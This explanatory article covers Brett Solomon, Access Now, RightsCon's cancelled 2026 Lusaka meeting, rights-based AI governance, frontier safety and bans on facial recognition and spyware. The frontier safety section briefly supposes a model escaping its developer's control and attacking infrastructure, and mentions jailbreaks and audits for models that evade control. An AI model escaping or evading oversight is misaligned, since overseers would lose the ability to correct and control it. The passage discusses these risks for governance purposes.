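# Brett Solomon and Access Now on AI, surveillance and human rights

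## Who is Brett Solomon, and what are Access Now and RightsCon?

Brett Solomon is an Australian human rights campaigner who co-founded Access Now, an international non-profit that defends human rights in the digital world. He was its executive director from 2009 until July 2024 and founded RightsCon, its annual conference. Solomon and Access Now want governments to control artificial intelligence through international human rights law, the treaties and rulings that bind states to respect and protect people's rights. They also want outright bans on biometric surveillance in public spaces, which identifies people by their faces or other bodily traits, and on commercial spyware, software sold mostly to governments for secretly reading and controlling a target's phone or computer. Access Now's staff wrote and voiced much of its AI policy, so Solomon did not necessarily state the organisation's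 positions himself. *A pathway forward for digital rights* (Solomon, 2024), the memo he published on leaving, is the fullest account of his own views.

### From Amnesty to Access Now

Solomon studied arts and law at the University of Sydney and then took a master's degree in international law at the University of New South Wales. According to the International Institute of Communications' *Brett Solomon*, he worked as campaign coordinator at Amnesty International Australia, mainly on refugees and asylum seekers, the arms trade and national security. He then moved to the development charity Oxfam Australia, where he founded the International Youth Parliament, a network of young activists from 140 countries.

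Next came GetUp, an Australian group that began organising political campaigns over the internet in August 2005. Solomon did not found it; Jeremy Heimans, David Madden and Amanda Tattersall did. He was its first executive director, the title that appears both in the Institute's biography and in the note that Advance published when it gave him an award in 2013. The dates fit. When he left in 2008, Hanney, in *BrettUp! moves on*, reported that he had run the group for three years and that its membership had grown in that time from barely 20,000 to nearly 300,000. (Advance's figure of more than 600,000 is GetUp's size in 2013, well after his departure.)

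He went to New York as campaign director of Avaaz, which was roughly a worldwide version of Australia's GetUp and already had more than 3.5 million members. Solomon told Hanney that "global popular opinion has become the new superpower", which suggests he expected a lot from online organising at the time.

Protests in Iran tested that expectation a year later. In June 2009 Iranians protested against the declared re-election of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, using Twitter, Facebook and YouTube to organise and to show the world what was happening, while the government jailed journalists. Solomon (2024) dates the founding of Access Now to that summer. He founded the group, at first called Access, with Cameran Ashraf, Sina Rabbani and Kim Pham, and it circulated video footage from Iran. Looking back in his memo, Solomon concluded from Iran, Egypt and Myanmar that governments intent on keeping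 power would turn the same technology into a means of control.

### What Access Now does

By 2013 Access had offices in New York, Brussels, Santiago and Tunis. When Solomon left, Access Now (2024) had more than 140 staff.

Access Now's most practical service is its Digital Security Helpline for civil society (organisations independent of governments and companies, such as charities and campaign groups). Helpline staff deal with phishing, malware, spyware, doxxing (publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them), and attacks that flood a website with traffic until it fails. According to Solomon's memo, the helpline has logged almost 20,000 cases since 2013. Access Now has also given more than 9.7 million US dollars in grants since 2015 to at least 180 groups in 66 countries, an average of roughly 54,000 dollars per group.

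The rest of Access Now's work is persuasion. Its policy staff analyse draft laws and lobby legislators, companies and the United Nations, while its campaigners try to build public pressure for the same demands. Its best-known campaign is #KeepItOn, a coalition against internet shutdowns, which are deliberate disruptions of access by the authorities. The coalition recorded at least 1,500 shutdowns between 2016 and Solomon's departure.

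These totals are large for an organisation of its size, but they measure activity. In the memo, Solomon distinguishes outputs, such as giving someone digital security support, from outcomes, such as that person being safer. He says reports, too, matter only if they lead a decision-maker to change course. By that standard, the helpline and grant figures show the work's reach but not how many people it protected.

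### The legal ideas behind the campaigns

Digital rights are human rights as they apply to digital technology. Solomon has always counted five as central: privacy, freedom of expression, freedom of opinion, freedom of association and access to information. He adds that the pandemic widened the list, because when schooling, health care and work depend on digital systems, the rights to them do too. The term refers to existing rights that most states have accepted in treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966.

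Under that treaty, states must respect the rights, which means not violating them, and protect people against violations by others, including companies. A state fails in the first duty if its police unlawfully hack a reporter's phone, and arguably fails in the second if a data broker sells the reporter's location data to anyone who pays and no law prohibits it.

Companies do not sign human rights treaties, so the main international standard for them is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and victims should have access to a remedy. Companies meet their responsibility through human rights due diligence, a continuing duty to find, prevent and remedy the harm they do to people's rights. The Principles are not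 legally binding, but legislatures can require due diligence by law. Solomon likewise writes that the private sector's role is to respect human rights, not to regulate. He doubts that companies will respect rights unprompted, and calls them "fair-weather friends".

Few of the rights at issue are absolute. A government may restrict expression or privacy if the restriction passes three tests:

- **Legality.** A public law, clear enough for people to foresee its effect, must authorise the restriction.
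- **Necessity.** The restriction must actually serve a legitimate aim, such as public safety, and convenience is not enough.
- **Proportionality.** The harm to rights must not outweigh the benefit, and the government must choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

Suppose a government cuts off the internet across a province after a riot. A statute may allow this, and restoring calm is a legitimate aim. But the shutdown also silences people who had no part in the violence and stops them from calling for help, so it will probably fail on proportionality even if it passes the other tests. In his memo, Solomon judges shutdowns categorically rather than case by case, writing that intentional disruptions of the internet are "always an attack on human rights". He makes the same kind of judgment about spyware and biometric surveillance.

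### RightsCon

Access Now held the first RightsCon in October 2011 as the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference, close to the companies whose conduct it discussed. The Egyptian activist Alaa Abd El Fattah told technology firms there that human rights defenders could not count on them to lead. The February 2025 conference in Taipei drew more than 5,000 people from 154 countries.

RightsCon is meant to bring together civil society groups, which run the event, with government officials and hundreds of companies. Alongside the public panels there are workshops, roundtables and private meetings, where a campaigner can press an engineer or a diplomat without an audience. In his memo, Solomon explains that he values this mix because he thinks campaigns are most likely to win with civil society, champions inside government "and a company or two on our side".

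RightsCon has covered AI since at least 2018, when Amnesty International and Access Now used the conference to launch the Toronto Declaration, on discrimination by machine learning systems. RightsCon 2025 was one of the places where Access Now brought together specialists in peace negotiations to discuss how warring parties might stop digital attacks, according to its *Digital ceasefire*. Solomon has since extended that discussion to AI-enabled systems.

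RightsCon moves between countries and depends on its hosts. When it met in Costa Rica in 2023, more than 300 people who had applied for visas on arrival, most of them from the Global South, could not get in. Access Now promised that year to bring the conference back to Africa, and later chose Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, for 5 to 8 May 2026.

### The collapse of the Lusaka meeting

Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026), published on 1 May, gives a day-by-day account. The organisation had a signed memorandum with Zambia's Ministry of Technology and Science, and the government endorsed the conference in a press release on 26 April. The next day the ministry telephoned to say that Chinese diplomats were pressing the government because Taiwanese civil society participants planned to attend in person. Soon afterwards immigration officers were telling arriving participants that the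 event was cancelled. State-owned media announced a postponement on the evening of 28 April, but Access Now received no formal notice until the next day, when the ministry sent a letter over WhatsApp. Several sources then told the organisers informally that, to go ahead, they would have to moderate certain topics and exclude groups at risk, including the Taiwanese participants, both in person and online. Access Now refused. It also considered a postponement impossible because more than 500 sessions were planned.

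The government's public explanation did not mention China. The technology minister first said that some speakers' "administrative and security clearances" were outstanding. In its statement of 29 April, which Amnesty International (2026) quoted, the information ministry said that it needed fuller disclosure of the discussion themes so that the summit would align with Zambia's national values and policy priorities. Access Now replied that officials had received the programme information in earlier meetings and that nobody had raised such concerns.

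Outside observers had trouble establishing what role China played. A member of the Lusaka organising committee gave Human Rights Watch (2026) much the same account as Access Now, but Human Rights Watch said it could not independently verify Chinese involvement. A Zambian news outlet reported that officials were uneasy about Taiwanese delegates speaking against China in a venue refurbished with Chinese money. Eric Olander of the China Global South Project, quoted by Lingua Sinica, complained that human rights groups had blamed China "despite providing no evidence". An analyst on New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) described how Beijing uses other countries' dependence on it as leverage, which makes the allegation plausible but is not evidence about this decision.

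The Zambian scholar Sishuwa Sishuwa attributed the cancellation to domestic politics. A general election was due in August, the authorities had been arresting critics under laws on sedition, hate speech and cybercrime, and thousands of visiting activists would have drawn attention to the arrests. He suggested that Chinese pressure was a convenient pretext. Just Security saw evidence of both Chinese coercion and Zambia's own turn toward repression. *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon* (Li, 2026) also examines how diplomatic pressure and domestic politics intersected before the election.

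That combined reading fits the reported conditions best. Pressure from Beijing would explain why the government singled out Taiwanese participants, while worry about its election would better explain why it also demanded control over a wide range of topics. But Access Now heard the conditions by word of mouth, and the main evidence for Chinese pressure is still what Zambian officials reportedly told the organisers.

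Access Now also gave differing figures for how many people it had expected at the event, which did not take place. On 1 May it expected more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online, about 3,700 in all. In July RightsCon (2026) wrote that more than 5,000 were supposed to meet "in Zambia and online", with no breakdown. The May figures are more precise. The 5,000 may be a planning figure, since the ticket page had advertised a network of the same size for Lusaka.

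After a survey that drew more than 1,400 responses, the organisers scheduled a smaller online replacement, the RightsCon Continues Summit, to run for 24 hours from 22 to 23 September 2026 on the theme of resilience, adaptation and movement building. The registration page of RightsCon (2026) listed more than 50 sessions, about a tenth of the Lusaka programme, with participants choosing how much to pay. The July plan also included a presence at partner organisations' events for the rest of the year, but gave no host or date for 2027.

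### New leaders, and Solomon's turn to war and peace

Solomon announced in February 2024 that he would step down, and he left on 19 July. Joe Steele, the chief operating officer, filled in until 1 October, when Alejandro Mayoral Baños, an activist and academic who had founded the Indigenous Friends Association, took over. Since January 2026 Mayoral Baños has shared the post with Arzu Geybulla, an Azerbaijani journalist and long-serving board member. Access Now's *Strengthening The Foundation* (2026) says the board wanted more leadership capacity, a better balance of work and stronger fundraising at a time of shrinking budgets and rising authoritarianism.

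Solomon is now a non-resident senior research fellow at the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley School of Law. He studies digital ceasefires there, which are agreements between warring parties to stop cyberattacks, internet shutdowns and similar operations as well as the shooting. According to Unsound's *Brett Solomon*, Cambridge University Press will publish his book *Digital Ceasefire* in early 2027.

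He had already made this argument in an opinion article the week he left Access Now. He wanted digital terms attached to ordinary ceasefires because civilians in a war zone need a connection to find shelter, reach aid and locate their families, yet peace agreements barely mention it. Solomon and Popken (2025), in *For True Peace, Ceasefires Must Address Digital Warfare, Too*, counted 103 shutdowns by warring parties in 11 countries during 2024, and knew of no ceasefire that had prohibited them. The closest precedent they found was the 2022 agreement between Ethiopia and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which provided for restoring "essential services".

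When Access Now presented the idea of a digital ceasefire at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025, representatives of the public sector, technology companies and civil society raised serious objections, which Dewan (2026) recorded in *Toward a Digital Ceasefire*. People under bombardment want the bombing to stop first. Many attackers are criminals or volunteer hackers who take no part in negotiations, and tracing a cyberattack to its source can take months or years, by which time a ceasefire may have collapsed for other reasons. Some participants feared that a party could use a minor digital breach as an excuse to resume bombing. A separate digital agreement might prevent that, but it would double the diplomatic work. The participants thought an annex, which Solomon prefers, was more likely in practice, though it could overload agreements that are already fragile.

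Solomon discusses AI in both weaponry and propaganda. His 2024 article lists the use of AI to target airstrikes among the ways armed forces turn technology against people, and his memo adds autonomous weapons. He and Popken describe AI-generated content in the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, including text messages that falsely warned thousands of Israelis of a halt to fuel supplies. They want future ceasefires to include restraint on "AI-enabled systems that threaten citizens", but do not specify which systems that covers or how monitors would check compliance.

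The Paris discussion leaned toward limiting a ceasefire to purely cyber operations. Dewan reports that this would be easier to enforce, but it would leave out self-guided drones that drop physical bombs, which are among the AI-enabled systems most dangerous to civilians. The Berkeley center is still drafting model terms for negotiators. HRC's *Digital Ceasefire & De-escalation Handbook* (2026), a working draft from October, begins its list of prohibited operations with internet shutdowns and attacks on internet infrastructure.

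## Why does Solomon want AI governed by human rights law?

Solomon wants human rights law to govern AI because he considers ethics too subjective to restrain governments and companies. Human rights law already sets out which rights states must protect and entitles victims to a remedy. Solomon makes this argument in a few paragraphs of his July 2024 memo. Earlier work by Access Now's staff contains the evidence for several steps in the argument.

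### The argument in the memo

Solomon expects AI to affect every profession, as personal computers did in the 1980s and 1990s. His first objection is to how much data it uses. Developers improve their models by training them on more data, which gives them a reason to collect everything they can. Data protection law is based on the opposite principle, data minimisation, under which an organisation should collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. Solomon calls data protection "the holy grail" and considers AI's demand for data "fundamentally at odds" with it.

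Taken literally, this would condemn many large models themselves, not just their misuse. Amnesty International comes close to that conclusion in *Unlawful by design*, which argues that generative AI built on unlawful web scraping (the automated copying of websites) depends on mass invasions of privacy, and calls for a prohibition. Solomon's memo does not go that far. He wants to "constrain and control" AI, and calls for bans only on spyware and biometric surveillance in public spaces.

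He also argues that AI repeats existing discrimination while seeming neutral. A hiring model trained on past successful employees will tend to favour people who resemble them. Removing race from the data may not help, because postcode or education can act as a proxy for it. Rejected applicants see only a score, which looks objective and so makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Solomon calls attempts to hand nuanced decisions to machines "catastrophic", giving as examples content moderation, hiring, school monitoring, predictive policing and border control.

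He cites no cases for that judgment, but Andersen provides evidence in *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Access Now published in November 2018. Andersen describes an investigation in which the news organisation ProPublica compared the risk scores that software gave more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county with their later criminal records. Only 20 per cent of the people the software predicted would commit violent crimes did so, and the investigators found heavy bias against black defendants.

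Solomon warns policymakers against being "seduced by the subjectivity of ethics". A company that writes its own principles also interprets them and can drop them. In February 2025, seven months after the memo, Google revised the principles that had kept its AI out of surveillance and weapons, according to Access Now's *AI Action Summit*.

Human rights law also involves judgment, since reasonable judges disagree about whether an intrusion on privacy is proportionate. It differs from company ethics more in who decides. A court hears the person affected, gives its reasons in public and can order a government to stop, while a company's ethics board answers to the company.

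Solomon's claim that the law already has the necessary content is more doubtful. In a white paper for an Oxford University institute, the international lawyer Yuval Shany argues that human rights law lacks AI-specific norms at an intermediate level of detail, and makes a case for an "international AI bill of human rights". For example, the treaties guarantee equality but do not specify how far a model's error rates may differ between groups before the model counts as discriminatory. Existing law does better at specifying who owes a duty to whom.

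His other dated statements add little about AI in general. In October 2021 he told the privacy company Orchid that "nearly all of our rights are at risk", including the right to life, but Orchid's published account, *Access Now's Brett Solomon on Shifting Norms for Digital Rights* (2021), does not mention AI. His 2025 article with Popken is about AI in war.

### The Toronto Declaration

Six years before the memo, Amnesty International and Access Now drafted the Toronto Declaration, formally titled *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, to turn the same idea into instructions. They published it on 16 May 2018. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation had endorsed it by the launch, according to Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018).

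It deals with machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its definition of discrimination comes from the UN Human Rights Committee and covers distinctions on grounds such as race or sex that have the "purpose or effect" of denying people equal enjoyment of their rights. The word "effect" matters because a developer can build a discriminatory system without intending to.

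Under the Declaration, a state should check a system for discrimination before buying it and keep testing it once it is running. It should tell the public where it uses machine learning and allow independent audits. In high-risk contexts it should not use "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can properly examine. A state keeps these duties when it hires a contractor, and it must also protect people against discrimination by companies, including through binding laws.

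As part of their human rights due diligence, companies should identify likely discrimination, act to prevent it, track the results and publish the findings. If a system carries a significant risk of human rights abuse, the developer should submit it to an independent audit. If the risk is too high or the company cannot mitigate it, the company should not deploy the system in that context.

The drafters recognise that victims may never learn how a system reached its decision, and that the body using it may be unable to explain. They therefore want ways to seek a remedy in place before a system is deployed. Companies should name the people responsible for providing redress, subject to appeal and judicial review. States should provide reparation, which can include compensation, sanctions against those responsible and guarantees that the violation will not recur. The drafters concede that this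 may require new laws.

Endorsing the Declaration creates no legal duty. Its clearest influence is on Access Now's own work, including a 2018 report that adapted the Declaration's due diligence steps. In autumn 2024, Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* described the Declaration as a call for enforceable law amid a surge in "toothless" ethics guidelines, and criticized the laws governments had since adopted as full of exemptions. It offers no evidence that the Declaration shaped those laws.

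### The 2018 report

*Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, with Lindsey Andersen as lead author, covers much more than discrimination. Andersen went through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two main UN human rights covenants right by right, and added the right to data protection from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each right, she described how AI was already affecting it, where she had examples, and how it might affect it in the future.

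The resulting twelve headings range from fair trial, privacy and free expression to health, education and the right to marry. The evidence for them is uneven. Andersen could draw on investigations of courts and police, but the threat to the right to marry rests on conjecture about fertility screening.

Her most useful example is face recognition at the US border. About 75.9 million people arrived in the United States in 2016. If border officials had checked every face with software that was 99.9 per cent accurate, it would have misidentified 75,900 people. An agency might consider that error rate excellent, but each of those travellers could have a grievance.

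Andersen made four recommendations:

- **Data protection.** Comprehensive laws should cover governments and companies, with rights to see and correct data and to contest automated decisions.
- **Government use.** Officials should buy AI openly, assess its effect on human rights and cancel it if they cannot reduce a serious risk. People should be able to appeal, and a human should always have a part in decisions.
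- **Company use.** Firms should add due diligence, explanations and complaint procedures to their ethics policies.
- **Research.** Governments, companies, academics and civil society should investigate future harms and prepare responses.

The standards for government are higher because a state can imprison people and because its systems often build in political choices.

Andersen viewed ethics more favorably than Solomon later did. She called ethics and human rights "mutually reinforcing". In her view, ethical principles help developers set limits for themselves, while human rights define those limits more precisely and provide redress when someone crosses them. Her position is easier to defend than a choice between the two, and it is compatible with Solomon's milder remark that looking at ethics "is not enough".

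Access Now called the report a preliminary study and kept using it in its lobbying, including in a submission to the UN's special rapporteur on racism (Access Now, 2020).

### One refused claim

The Indian state of Telangana uses an automated system called Samagra Vedika to help administer welfare. Amnesty International's senior director of research and policy writes in *Paris summit showed policymakers ignore AI harm*, published by The Wire, that the system has kept eligible people from receiving welfare. Amnesty's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) reports that the system has excluded thousands of people.

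Suppose a system of this kind refuses a widow a food subsidy because it mistakes her for a car owner with a similar name. If the software company has an ethics code that promises fairness, she can quote it in a letter to the company, which may be embarrassed into correcting the error. But a voluntary code does not entitle her to a reply or oblige the welfare office to pay.

An early enough risk assessment might have helped the widow more. Testers could have noticed that the software mixes up similar names, and officials could have fixed it before anyone lost a meal. But if testers had found that the system wrongly refuses one claimant in a thousand, and officials had accepted that rate, her refusal would be one of the errors they had accepted. She could use a published assessment as evidence, but it would not entitle her to a hearing.

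A rights claim starts with her own case. Where national law implements the Declaration's standards, she can find out that software was involved, demand reasons and have an official reconsider the decision. If that fails, a court can restore the subsidy, award compensation and order the state to correct the system. If the errors mainly affect one religious or ethnic group, she can also claim discrimination.

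A person rejected by a private employer's hiring model cannot rely on the treaties alone. She needs a national discrimination law and enough information about other applicants to prove her case. That takes time and probably a lawyer, and she has to support herself in the meantime.

Andersen's report left out the right to social security because she had found no documented violations involving AI and expected none soon. The Telangana case shows that this judgment quickly became outdated. It also suggests that rights claims and risk assessments work best together, although which should come first became a central dispute over the EU's AI Act.

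### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and focused on the most powerful models. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records its view that AI was developing at unprecedented speed.

While Solomon still led it, Access Now joined more than 100 organisations and individuals in an open letter protesting against the AI Summit. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the signatories objected to a closed-door event preoccupied with "remote 'existential risks'" while algorithms were already firing workers and police were using biometric surveillance. They argued that dealing with present harms would also "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

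A year later Access Now's tone was much harsher. It described the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, as a threat to rights-based AI governance. It accused AI safety groups aligned with the movement of a "radically utilitarian" approach and complained of fear-mongering over "science fiction risks that will never materialize". Solomon had left by then, and his memo contains no similar criticism. He had advised activists to direct their criticism at those causing the deepest harm rather than at potential allies who see things differently.

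After the Paris summit of February 2025, Access Now welcomed a new fund for public interest AI but called the event a missed opportunity. The organisers had invited few civil society groups and put rapid innovation first. The summit also fell short of UN General Assembly resolutions against AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

Access Now also took part in the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It co-organised a session on the security of large language models and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, as part of the official programme (Access Now, 2026).

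These later summits complicate the argument that talk of catastrophe crowds out human rights. *Reframing Impact* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original focus on safety gave way to "action" and then to "impact". Human rights did not become the focus instead. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and civil society, found that the New Delhi declaration fell short on human rights and had no mechanism for tracking voluntary commitments. In Paris, according to the Amnesty director in The Wire, officials promoted their countries as the next place to invest. Economic competition seems to have drawn attention away from both safety and human rights.

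### The case for frontier safety

Frontier safety is work to prevent the most capable AI models from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. The case for it is that even a small chance of catastrophe would justify strict precautions before release. Companies are building models that act more and more independently, but they cannot yet verify how these models will behave in every situation. A model might help a terrorist make a pathogen, or escape its developer's control and attack essential infrastructure. Either could cause so many deaths and such lasting damage that no later remedy would matter.

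Access Now's own work supports parts of this. Its May 2023 guide, *What you need to know about generative AI and human rights*, warned that users can easily "jailbreak" a model by getting round the filters that block harmful output. The warning was about toxic and illegal content, but the same weakness could let through instructions for a weapon. The New Delhi session covered the effect of advanced AI on the resilience of critical services.

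By contrast, Access Now gives no argument for its prediction that the feared risks will "never materialize". Its record on timing is also poor. In 2018 Andersen reported that researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence, which would perform well across a range of intellectual tasks, for "at least decades". Eight years later, general-purpose models do expert work in many fields. The charge of utilitarianism does not rebut concern about these risks either, since the right to life is reason enough to object to being killed by an AI system.

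When Solomon's memo discusses controlling AI, he means binding the people who build and use it. The memo does not discuss humans losing control of AI. He comes closest to the frontier safety view when he warns that quantum computing combined with AI would "supercharge" harmful uses and make safeguards harder to establish. He calls the climate crisis, rather than AI, the "existential challenge of our generation".

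Access Now's emphasis had changed little by July 2026, when its policy analyst Franco Giandana Gigena addressed a UN meeting on AI governance. In *Oral Statement* (2026), he called AI "a governable technology" and criticised companies that put acceleration above all other concerns. Many frontier safety researchers make the same criticism, but he did not mention catastrophic accidents or loss of control.

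### Can human rights law prevent a catastrophe?

Someone who works on frontier safety might reply that human rights law acts too late. Courts usually hear cases brought by identifiable people whom a state has already harmed. An unprecedented disaster has no earlier victims to bring a case, and the worst disasters might leave no working courts to hear one.

Human rights law also includes duties to prevent harm. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to protect life by law, and in its General Comment 36 of 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee extended that duty to reasonably foreseeable threats. The European Court of Human Rights enforced a similar duty in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, holding that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act on an expert warning about methane at a rubbish tip, where an explosion killed 39 people. The due diligence provisions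 of the Toronto Declaration also tell companies not to deploy a system whose risks they cannot mitigate.

The objection is stronger against the way the law works in practice. The court's final judgment came in 2004, 11 years after the explosion. Experts also understood methane well, but they disagree about how likely a loss of control over AI is, so a government could argue that it was not reasonably foreseeable. Under due diligence, the company judges whether its own risk is too high, unless a legislature gives that decision to someone else. At a discussion in Geneva on prohibited uses of AI, the Global Network Initiative recorded that accountability remained "fragmented, local, and ineffective", with persistent barriers in the most severe cases.

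Human rights law can therefore oblige a government to guard against an AI catastrophe, but it does not specify which tests a model must pass or when a regulator should halt its training. Frontier safety researchers are trying to answer those questions. Their answers would supply some of the detail Shany finds missing, and a legal duty would leave governments less free to ignore those answers.

### Measures both camps support

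Independent audits are the most obvious common ground between the two camps. An auditor of hiring software compares its errors across groups of applicants, while an auditor of a frontier model looks for dangerous abilities and signs that it evades control. Both auditors need access the developer cannot refuse. Both camps also want testing before deployment and someone with the power to stop a system that fails.

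Advocates of human rights and of frontier safety also both want incident reporting, though the reports would go to different people. The Toronto Declaration suggests that companies disclose specific instances of discrimination and tell those affected how to challenge a decision. For frontier safety, the reports are most urgently needed by a regulator who can act before an accident spreads, and one law could require both kinds of reporting.

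Access Now and many frontier safety researchers disagree more about openness. Giandana Gigena wants developers to share models with "meaningful openness", balanced by safeguards, so that countries outside the rich West can build their own expertise. Access Now's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a post from October 2026 that presents openness as a path to long-term independence. Many frontier safety researchers would withhold the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the most dangerous models, because nobody can recall them once they are public. Access Now worries that this restriction could leave control with the few companies it already distrusts.

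That dispute need not prevent cooperation on audits. Solomon advises activists to form "unusual alliances" and to set disagreements aside for a single bill or policy when they share an interest in it, as long as core values are not in question. Working together on a law for independent audits and incident reports would fit that advice.

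## Why ban biometric surveillance and spyware instead of regulating them?

Solomon accepts regulation for most technology but wants bans on commercial spyware and biometric surveillance in public spaces. In his 2024 memo, he writes that these tools are so open to abuse that they are "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". He argues that nobody can effectively limit their power to target journalists, human rights defenders, migrants and minorities, and that governments must act before they lose the chance to rein in these tools. The memo gives this argument only one paragraph, and the fuller reasoning comes from campaigns that Access Now ran with other groups from 2021 onward.

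### Checking one face or searching a crowd

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it uses one-to-one matching, also called verification. It compares the face in front of the camera with one stored template to check whether they belong to the same person. The owner chose to enrol, and the template can stay on the phone.

One-to-many matching, or identification, compares a face with a whole database to find out whose it is. The person need not cooperate or even know. British police use a version called live facial recognition, and *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how it works. A camera captures the faces of passers-by, and software converts each face into a set of numbers and compares it with those of people on a police watchlist. If the similarity score reaches a preset threshold, officers receive an alert and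 compare the two images. If it does not, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's biometric data. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more wanted people.

### The 2021 open letter

Access Now worked with Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, European Digital Rights, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and the Brazilian consumer group IDEC to draft an open letter calling for a global ban on biometric surveillance. They published it on 7 June 2021, when Access Now counted more than 175 signatories. By December, its *Ban Biometric Surveillance* page gave the number as more than 200. Access Now's policy analysts, not Solomon, spoke for the organisation at the launch.

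The full text of the *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021), in Statewatch's copy, mainly targets one-to-many matching in places that are open to the public or that people cannot avoid, such as parks, schools, workplaces, stations and housing developments. It covers voices and ways of walking as well as faces. The ban would apply to private companies and every level of government. Police could not get around it by using data collected by companies, and prosecutors could not use the results as evidence. There would be no exception for finding a missing child or a terrorist.

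The main demand does not cover phone unlocking, but the drafters warn that one-to-one systems can also create large central databases that are later used for another purpose. They also object to software that claims to detect gender or emotion, because they consider the science behind it unsound.

The drafters' central premise is that no technical or legal safeguard "could ever fully eliminate the threat". Read literally, that is a standard hardly any police power could meet, since no safeguard fully eliminates the danger of firearms or phone taps either. They therefore also need to show that the remaining harm outweighs any benefit. They assert that it always does, but they do not measure the benefit.

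Their arguments about consent and fear are better. People cannot refuse a scan if the only way to avoid it is to stay off the street, and someone who might be identified at a demonstration may decide not to go. Removing names from the data would not solve this, because the software could still single a person out and follow them. Daniel Leufer, then Access Now's Europe policy analyst, told Coda Story that even a pause would be inadequate, because people will feel watched if the cameras stay up and "they could be on, they could be off". The drafters also rejected a moratorium, because they thought the evidence gathered during one would only confirm the need for a ban.

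### What better accuracy would change

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the error rate. For example, if police scan a million faces in search of ten wanted people, and the software wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of the others to someone on the watchlist, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it also finds all ten wanted people, only about one alert in a hundred will be correct.

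Real systems now have a much lower rate of false alerts. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, London's Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, a rate of about 0.0003 per cent. At that rate, the million scans would produce three false alerts, and ten of the 13 alerts would be correct.

This would nearly defeat a campaign based on error alone. But the arithmetic is the same if the ten people are strike organisers and the government wants to know which meetings they attend. The lower error rate would let officers follow the organisers across a city instead of wasting time on strangers. The open letter argued in 2021 that better accuracy would only perfect the systems "as instruments of surveillance".

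Errors may still affect some groups more than others. Eight of the ten people in the London false alerts were Black. The police called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on who walked past the cameras. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 2,400 times if a quarter of the passers-by were Black, and about once in 18 times if half were. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, because software is more likely to confuse people who look alike.

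### The case for regulated use

Police and ministers argue that facial recognition finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* credits it with more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, about a quarter of them for violence against women and girls, and more than 1,400 charges or cautions. The force also cites National Physical Laboratory tests that found the software balanced across ethnic groups and sexes at the thresholds police use, and says 80 per cent of Londoners support the technology.

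Police tested facial recognition cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, south London. Over six months, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or roughly one for every 2,700 people scanned, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent against the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the Home Office does not compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras.

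Results elsewhere were much worse. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The scans led to one false match and no arrests.

Campaigners dispute what counts as success. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, told the BBC that most of the people the London system flagged were not wanted for arrest. Police would reply that checking on people is part of the purpose. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, they used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested the seven who had broken their legal conditions. The stops also show how a tool that police defend as a way to catch fugitives can become a routine check on people who are free to be there.

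The campaigners' main objection, regardless of the number of arrests, is that scanning every passer-by makes everyone a suspect by default. Eight groups made this argument in August 2026 when they asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its plans for live facial recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*).

### What the High Court decided

Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in the High Court, which dismissed their case in April 2026. In February 2024 the system had matched Thompson to his brother, who was on a watchlist. The force describes review by trained officers as a crucial safeguard, but the officers who stopped Thompson doubted the match and still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused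 to give fingerprints. The force later agreed to pay him a settlement.

The court found the policy clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Officers may use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. They must assess proportionality each time. According to the High Court's summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the claimants neither argued that the technology was unlawful in principle nor challenged the policy's proportionality.

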